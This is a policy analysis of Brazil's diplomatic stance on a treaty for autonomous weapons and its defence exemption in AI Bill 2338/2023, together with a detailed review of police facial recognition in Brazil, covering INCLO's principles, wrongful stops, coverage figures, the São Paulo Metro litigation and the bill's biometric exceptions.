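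Brazil has supported at least one treaty that the major powers boycotted. With Austria, Ireland, Mexico and two other states, it sponsored the General Assembly resolution that opened talks on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state took part. This suggests Brazil might accept negotiations under the General Assembly more readily than a second Oslo Process. Austria, Ireland and Mexico were also among its partners in the 2026 proposal.

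Campaigners also want a forum that all willing states and civil society can join. Brazil has a fair answer, having noted in 2023 that the expert group already works in practice like an open-ended group, with observer states, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations taking an active part. These participants can speak but have no say in the consensus.

The choice of forum depends largely on what a treaty is meant to do. If it has to bind the countries with the most advanced weapons, it needs their consent, and they already negotiate in the CCW. But after November 2026, Russia seems unlikely to agree in 2028 to rules it has just refused even to negotiate. A treaty under the General Assembly could set a standard sooner, but Brazil would then have to accept limits on its forces that Russia and the United States did not share. Because the CCW has not adopted a protocol since 2003, the case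 for staying in it now rests mostly on fairness between states.

### Weapons that target people

Brazil and the coalition both favour a treaty that combines prohibitions with limits on use, but they define the prohibitions differently. In its October statement to the First Committee, Stop Killer Robots (2025) again singled out systems that target people. Brazil's working paper refers only to "prohibitions on some types". Digital Watch, which follows digital diplomacy, describes Brazil as favouring a ban on completely autonomous weapons. Such a ban would depend on how much people control a weapon rather than on what it attacks.

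A gun on the perimeter of a military base could detect and fire at anyone who approaches, while a soldier watches on a screen and can switch it off. A treaty built around human control might permit the gun, with limits on where and for how long it could operate. The coalition would ban it, however well supervised, because it selects people as targets.

The laws of war let soldiers attack enemy soldiers, so states that want only limits can ask why a machine should not be allowed to attack a person whom a soldier may lawfully shoot. They can add that tanks have crews, so a weapon that attacks vehicles also kills people. The campaigners' ban is easier to apply, because engineers and inspectors can establish whether a manufacturer designed a weapon to detect people, whereas governments could argue indefinitely about whether an operator had enough control. The International Committee of the Red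 Cross, a mainstream body, has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

Brazil has not ruled out this prohibition. The seven-state proposal of October 2026 left specific prohibitions to the negotiators, who were to build on the expert group's elements. That may have made it easier for states to sign, but it also postponed the question on which campaigners most need Brazil's support.

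### What the armed forces want to keep

At the Rio Seminar, Admiral Alvaro Monteiro, of the navy's centre for political and strategic studies, said that artificial intelligence could make weapons more accurate and reduce the resources that armed forces spend, "especially human ones". A smaller force could then do more while putting fewer of its own people at risk. This matters to Brazil, which has very long borders and coasts, though Monteiro spoke of armed forces in general.

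He was wary of removing people altogether. He asked whether it made sense to develop lethal weapons that humans do not control, and how anyone could be sure that engineers had built human ethics into them correctly. He proposed putting as much effort into legal rules as into the technology. But he warned that states at different technological levels would resist rules they thought might amount to "technological curtailment". The phrase has a history in Brazilian defence policy, where it refers to the barriers that advanced countries place on others' access to sensitive technology. An officer who thinks in these terms will worry that a treaty could make Brazil's disadvantage permanent.

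The worry is reasonable, but it can also support a treaty. If Brazil cannot keep up with the leading military powers, it benefits from rules that restrain them. The danger is rules that restrain only Brazil, which gives the armed forces a reason to share the diplomats' preference for the CCW. Candeas' 2020 formula already accommodated both ministries by balancing defence needs with humanitarian purposes.

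*Implicações legais do uso da inteligência artificial para autonomia do armamento* (2025), an article in the navy's journal, distinguishes three ways of using autonomous weapons. A person "in the loop" approves each attack, a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a weapon with people "out of the loop" acts alone. A ban on completely autonomous weapons would cover only the third. Brazil could therefore support such a ban in Geneva and still let its forces buy weapons that attack unless a supervisor stops them. The article also examines whether Brazil's proposed AI legislation covers autonomous weapons and what responsibilities their operators would have.

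### Defence uses in the AI bill

That legislation is Bill 2338/2023, a general law on artificial intelligence that sorts systems by risk and prohibits the most dangerous uses. In April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes presented a revised draft. Several rights groups and a research group at the federal public defenders' school objected in a joint submission published by Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of digital rights organisations. They called the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons "surprisingly permissive" and listed this problem directly after police use of facial recognition. They also complained that the draft's risk categories ignored violations that marginalised people in Brazil had already suffered.

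The version the Senate passed in December 2024 prohibits the use of AI in autonomous weapon systems, but an earlier article of the bill exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. Together, the two provisions would stop a police force from deploying an armed autonomous drone but would allow the army, the institution most likely to want such weapons, to deploy one that had no purpose other than national defence.

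Brazil's main AI law would place no binding limits on its own armed forces, even though its diplomats ask for such limits on every country's. A state that opposed a treaty could cite this exclusion as evidence that Brazil also wants to avoid restricting its military.

There are reasonable arguments for excluding military systems from the AI law, but they justify a separate military law better than they justify having no specific limits until a treaty exists. A treaty could take many years after the Review Conference. The European Union's AI Act also leaves out military systems, and a civilian regulator that checks credit scoring and hiring software is poorly placed to assess a missile. Brazil's forces would still be bound by the laws of war and any treaty Brazil ratified, whatever the AI law said. A country may also prefer not to give up a weapon before its potential adversaries do.

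Congress can still change the wording. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies said the Chamber was still drafting its text and needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill remained in the Chamber on 1 October (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). Deputies could keep the defence exclusion but make the ban on autonomous weapons an exception to it, which would bring the bill closer to Brazil's diplomatic position without regulating every military use of software.

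## Facial recognition in Brazil: ban, regulate or expand

Conectas' best-documented contribution to the debate on police cameras is the Portuguese edition of a report on police facial recognition by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO), which it published in 2025 with the digital rights group Instituto da Hora. The network has 17 national members, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Liberty in the United Kingdom. Conectas endorsed the report's principles but did not write them, because it joined the network in April 2025, after experts from the existing members had drawn them up.

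### Eighteen principles and a ban

INCLO's *De Olho nos Vigilantes* ("Eyes on the Watchers") calls for a ban on police use of facial recognition and sets out 18 principles for places where police use it anyway. INCLO describes these principles as minimum standards and says they do not endorse police use. It wants a ban because the law currently offers no safeguards and police cannot deploy the technology safely. Legislators could add safeguards, which would remove the first reason. Conectas and Instituto da Hora take a firmer position in their preface, writing that facial recognition should not be used in public security because its risks outweigh any possible benefits.

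The principles would require a specific law forbidding police to use facial recognition to identify protesters, journalists' sources or people near polling stations, or to guess anyone's emotions or future actions. Before any new use, a police force would have to present evidence of the problem, evidence that facial recognition would solve it, and reasons why less intrusive measures would not. It would have to repeat the assessment every year and switch off any system that failed. An independent supervisory body would have to be in place before a force deployed the technology.

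The most important principle for Brazil prohibits live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. Police could still run retrospective searches, comparing an image from an investigation with stored faces, if a judge authorised them beforehand. They could not question, arrest or detain anyone based on a match alone. A city that scans its streets for fugitives would break these rules however accurate its software was, so the principles effectively ban the systems most in dispute in Brazil.

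INCLO also wants defendants to learn how a facial recognition search against them worked. Its model is a June 2023 ruling by a New Jersey appeals court in the case of Francisco Arteaga, who was accused after such a search. The court ordered prosecutors to give him the software's source code, its error rates and the full list of candidates it had returned. With that list, a defence lawyer can see whether the software ranked other people above the accused.

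### Four Brazilian cases

The preface describes people whom facial recognition systems flagged to the police. At a street party in Aracaju, in the north-east, officers stopped a Black woman three times after the software flagged her. She wet herself in fear, and they took her away although she was innocent. Another system identified a soldier as a fugitive, reportedly because its operators had not followed protocol. In São Paulo in 2025, police held an 80-year-old Black man for ten hours after a camera at a public health clinic matched him to a white man accused of rape.

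An officer who compared the two men should have noticed the difference, which took no expertise to see. Human review is meant to catch such errors, but it failed here. INCLO attributes such failures partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a result because a machine produced it. Its principles therefore require evidence beyond the match, which would make officers look for a reason to doubt it.

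Police also arrested a pregnant woman at a health clinic after a camera identified her, and press reports linked the officers' rough handling of her to the early birth of her child. The preface does not describe this match as false. Better software might have spared the other three people, but it would not have helped her if the match was correct. Cameras in clinics may also keep people with outstanding warrants from seeking treatment.

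Four cases cannot show how often the systems make errors. INCLO proposes requiring police to give notice of misidentifications and publish yearly reports on them, but it counts only cases in which a human reviewer picks the wrong person and police then act. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of faces scanned and the number of alerts that officers dismissed.

### How far the cameras have spread

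Brazilian police began to adopt facial recognition widely after the country hosted the 2014 World Cup. The most thorough count comes from a survey released in May 2025 by CESeC, a security research centre at Candido Mendes University in Rio de Janeiro, and the Federal Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. According to *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025), the survey found that the systems mostly identify people without their knowledge. Carmo presented the survey to the Chamber of Deputies and put the total at 337 active projects, with 81 million people potentially under surveillance. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, CESeC's coordinator, Nunes, later gave figures of 442 projects and 87 million people.

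CESeC calculates its population figures by adding up the residents of municipalities where facial recognition cameras are in use or on trial in public places. This includes residents who never pass a camera but leaves out visitors, even those who pass one every day. The 81 million people counted, about 40% of Brazilians, therefore live where police could scan them. Between the two counts, the number of projects rose by 31% but the population covered rose by only 7%, which suggests that most of the new projects were in small towns or in places that already had cameras.

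### The case for more cameras

Police forces and city governments want facial recognition mainly to find people with outstanding warrants. A camera can compare every passer-by with a list of thousands of faces, which no officer could memorise. A judge has already ordered each arrest, so on this view the software only helps the state carry out court decisions. Victims of violent crime have a strong interest in these arrests. São Paulo's city government advertises the arrests made through its camera programme, Smart Sampa, on a public counter called the *Prisômetro*, roughly "arrest-o-meter".

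The counter is evidence that the system finds wanted people, but it does not show how many of them the police would have caught anyway, how many innocent people they stopped, or whether crime fell. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a joint statement with other groups, puts spending in Bahia at R$600 million since the state introduced facial recognition in 2019, and the cost of Smart Sampa at about R$10 million a month. It also reports that newly opened companies with no evident expertise won large contracts in Goiás.

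The same statement cites a finding that Bahia's system had a low hit rate and a high potential for error, and Nunes lists the failure to prevent crime among the technology's faults. But a hit rate is a poor measure of crime prevention, because a system could produce few correct alerts and still deter offenders, or produce many without affecting crime. A fair test would compare the change in crime after the cameras arrived with the change in similar towns that had none. Governments that spend hundreds of millions of reais on the technology should run that test.

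### The case for a ban

In 2022 Brazilian organisations sent an open letter to the jurists whom the Senate had appointed to draft an AI law, asking for a ban on facial recognition in public security. Their objection could still apply if the software became much more accurate, because police have to measure the face of everyone on a street to find one fugitive. Transparência Brasil and its partners argue that this treats every citizen as a potential offender. Sheila de Carvalho, of the free-expression group Article 19, has also argued that more accurate software would make people easier to track, including at protests.

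Passers-by cannot check which faces the system deletes or whom the police have put on the list of wanted people, and adding protesters to it would require no new equipment. A defender of the cameras can reply that police have always watched streets for wanted people, and that a system keeps less than an attentive officer remembers if it deletes every face that does not match. But the first tender for Smart Sampa already went beyond looking for wanted people. Palhares and Villela (2023) recount in *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa* that the city wanted 20,000 cameras that would also recognise "suspicious attitudes".

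A moratorium would be less permanent than a ban and would leave room to allow some uses later, but police forces that had already installed cameras would have to turn them off in the meantime. *Resolução 17*, a resolution on facial recognition by Brazil's National Human Rights Council (CNDH), cites a UN special rapporteur's call for a moratorium on surveillance tools of this kind.

### What the 90% figure shows

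Campaigners often say that more than 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil are Black. The figure comes from arrests that the Public Security Observatory Network, a group of research organisations, monitored in 2019. Later accounts put the sample at either 151 or 184 cases. The sample is small and comes from the technology's first year of wide use, so it cannot represent arrests in 2026.

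It also lacks a comparison group. In the 2022 census, about 56% of Brazilians and about 80% of people in Bahia described themselves as black or brown, the two categories that Brazilian statistics combine as Black. A sample with many arrests from Bahia would therefore have a large Black majority even if the software treated everyone alike. If courts issue warrants disproportionately against Black people, the watch lists will reflect that, and even accurate software will reproduce the disproportion.

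So the figure can show who bore the consequences of these arrests, but not that the software made more mistakes with Black faces. Showing that would require the rate of false matches per person scanned, broken down by race, under the conditions in which Brazilian police use the cameras. There are good reasons to expect a difference, and Nunes points to studies from 2025 in which bias persisted despite better technology. Whether the bias came from the software or from the list of warrants may matter little to the person arrested, but it affects the remedy, because engineers can improve the software, while the police and courts would have to correct a skewed list.

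### Could rules work?

Perhaps the best argument for regulated use is that Brazilian police already identify people badly without software. Mendonca (2024), in a University of Brasília thesis, cites a study by Rio de Janeiro's public defenders of people acquitted after police had used a photograph to identify them. They had spent an average of 281 days in jail, and 83% were Black. In one robbery case, the victim had described a man 1.70 metres tall, but the man convicted on the basis of a photograph was 1.95 metres tall. Software might do better than a police photo album if its error rates were known, every search were recorded and police had to find other evidence.

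The same thesis gives a reason to doubt that police would follow 18 principles on facial recognition, since they have ignored a simple rule about photographs. In 2022 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, set rules for identifying suspects, including a line-up of at least four people or photographs. The Rio defenders then examined 109 police inquiries opened between the rules' publication and the end of 2023. More than 80% rested solely on photographic identification, and none of the paperwork mentioned the rules.

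INCLO similarly asks whether demands for training and oversight could legitimise police use of facial recognition while only adding bureaucracy. Regulation would need consequences that police cannot easily avoid, such as courts refusing to admit matches obtained without authorisation. A ban would also need enforcement, but outsiders could detect breaches more easily because any working system would be illegal.

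### The São Paulo Metro lawsuit

With no specific law in place, opponents went to court. On 3 March 2022, the state and federal public defenders' offices, the consumer institute Idec, the media group Intervozes, Article 19 and the lawyers' collective CADHu sued the company that runs most of São Paulo's Metro. Conectas is not among the plaintiffs listed in Intervozes' *Lawsuit calls for a ban on the use of facial recognition technologies*. The plaintiffs hoped to set a precedent beyond the Metro, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022).

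The Metro had signed a R$58.6 million contract for about 5,000 cameras, some 600 of them with facial recognition. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the biometric part and award about R$42.8 million in collective damages. They argued that passengers had not consented, that the Metro had not dealt with the risk of leaks, and that errors would fall mostly on Black and transgender people. They also disputed the popular justification that the system would help find missing children, because children's faces change quickly.

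The Metro replied that it was modernising its surveillance and that facial identification was a small function for specific cases, such as finding a missing person or someone who had committed a crime in a station. It said it would overwrite images after thirty days and would not keep a database of particular people. It also relied on the public security exemption in Brazil's data protection law, claiming that a 1974 law made it the competent authority on its own premises. Mendonca disputes this because the constitution's exhaustive list of public security bodies does not include the Metro.

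The Metro cited a US government test with a false match rate of 0.1% as evidence that its software was accurate. The test used passport photographs, which are much clearer than an image of a commuter on an escalator. Even at 0.1%, scanning each of the Metro's four million daily passengers once would produce about 4,000 false matches a day. The company could avoid most of them by searching as rarely as it promised, but the number of false matches would then depend more on the company keeping its promise than on the software's accuracy.

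On 22 March 2022 Judge Cynthia Thomé let the Metro install the cameras but barred it from collecting and processing passengers' biometric data for facial recognition. She found that the Metro had not given precise information about how it would store images and use the system. The Metro appealed, and on 12 April the state's appeal court, the Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo (2022), kept the injunction for the time being because the system was not yet running and a delay would do no harm.

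The court lifted the injunction on 10 October 2022. According to Palhares and Villela, it saw no urgency or risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair, and considered the alleged risks premature and inconclusive. This is the latest known ruling, and it did not settle whether the system is lawful. In 2024 the suit was still waiting for expert evidence. The court's reasoning makes it difficult for opponents to stop a system before it operates, because they can hardly prove harm until passengers have suffered it.

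Smart Sampa took a similar course. The city suspended its tender in December 2022 after campaigners objected, then revived it. On 18 May 2023 a judge halted it again, citing a possible breach of the data protection law and the risk of reproducing structural racism. The Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo lists the suit under the name of Silvia Ferraro and others. An appeal judge allowed the tender to resume within days, J1 Diário reported.

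Opponents did better against ViaQuatro, the company that runs the Metro's Line 4. It had used cameras in advertising panels to read passengers' reactions, and because it had no policing role, it could not claim that it needed their faces to catch criminals. In May 2023 the appeal court raised the penalty against it fivefold to R$500,000, according to Idec (2023).

### Biometric rules in the AI bill

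Congress could settle much of this through Bill 2338/2023. The text the Senate passed in December 2024 prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, with exceptions. Police could use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's prior authorisation if there was reasonable evidence against the suspect, the offence was more than minor and it could not be proved by other means. They could also use it to look for crime victims and missing people, to respond to a grave and imminent threat to life, and to deal with people caught committing crimes that carry more than two years in prison. A final exception covers recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants.

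The exception for warrants would permit Smart Sampa's main function. A warrant authorises the arrest of one person, but the cameras must scan everyone else to find that person, and no judge has to approve the scanning. INCLO's principles would forbid this scanning. Transparência Brasil and its partners say the exceptions cover every current use in policing and prosecution, so the prohibition would have little effect.

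Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill in the Chamber, called the Senate's text "too restrictive" in late 2025, saying limits on facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. That December, the campaigners replied by asking him to create "mechanisms to regulate" the technology in public spaces. They still considered mass biometric surveillance unconstitutional, but their immediate request was much more modest than the ban they wanted in 2022.

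Delay in legislating favours the police forces that already have cameras. The data protection law calls for a separate law on public security data, which Congress has not passed. Transparência Brasil maintains, as the national data protection authority did in 2023, that the existing law's principles and rights still apply to the police. But principles give a judge less to enforce than a specific prohibition would. In July 2026, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* reported that Congress had put off the vote on the AI bill until after that year's elections. By 1 October, 37 other proposals had been attached to the bill in the Chamber, according to Senado Notícias. The Senate will have to vote on any changes the deputies make before the bill can become law.
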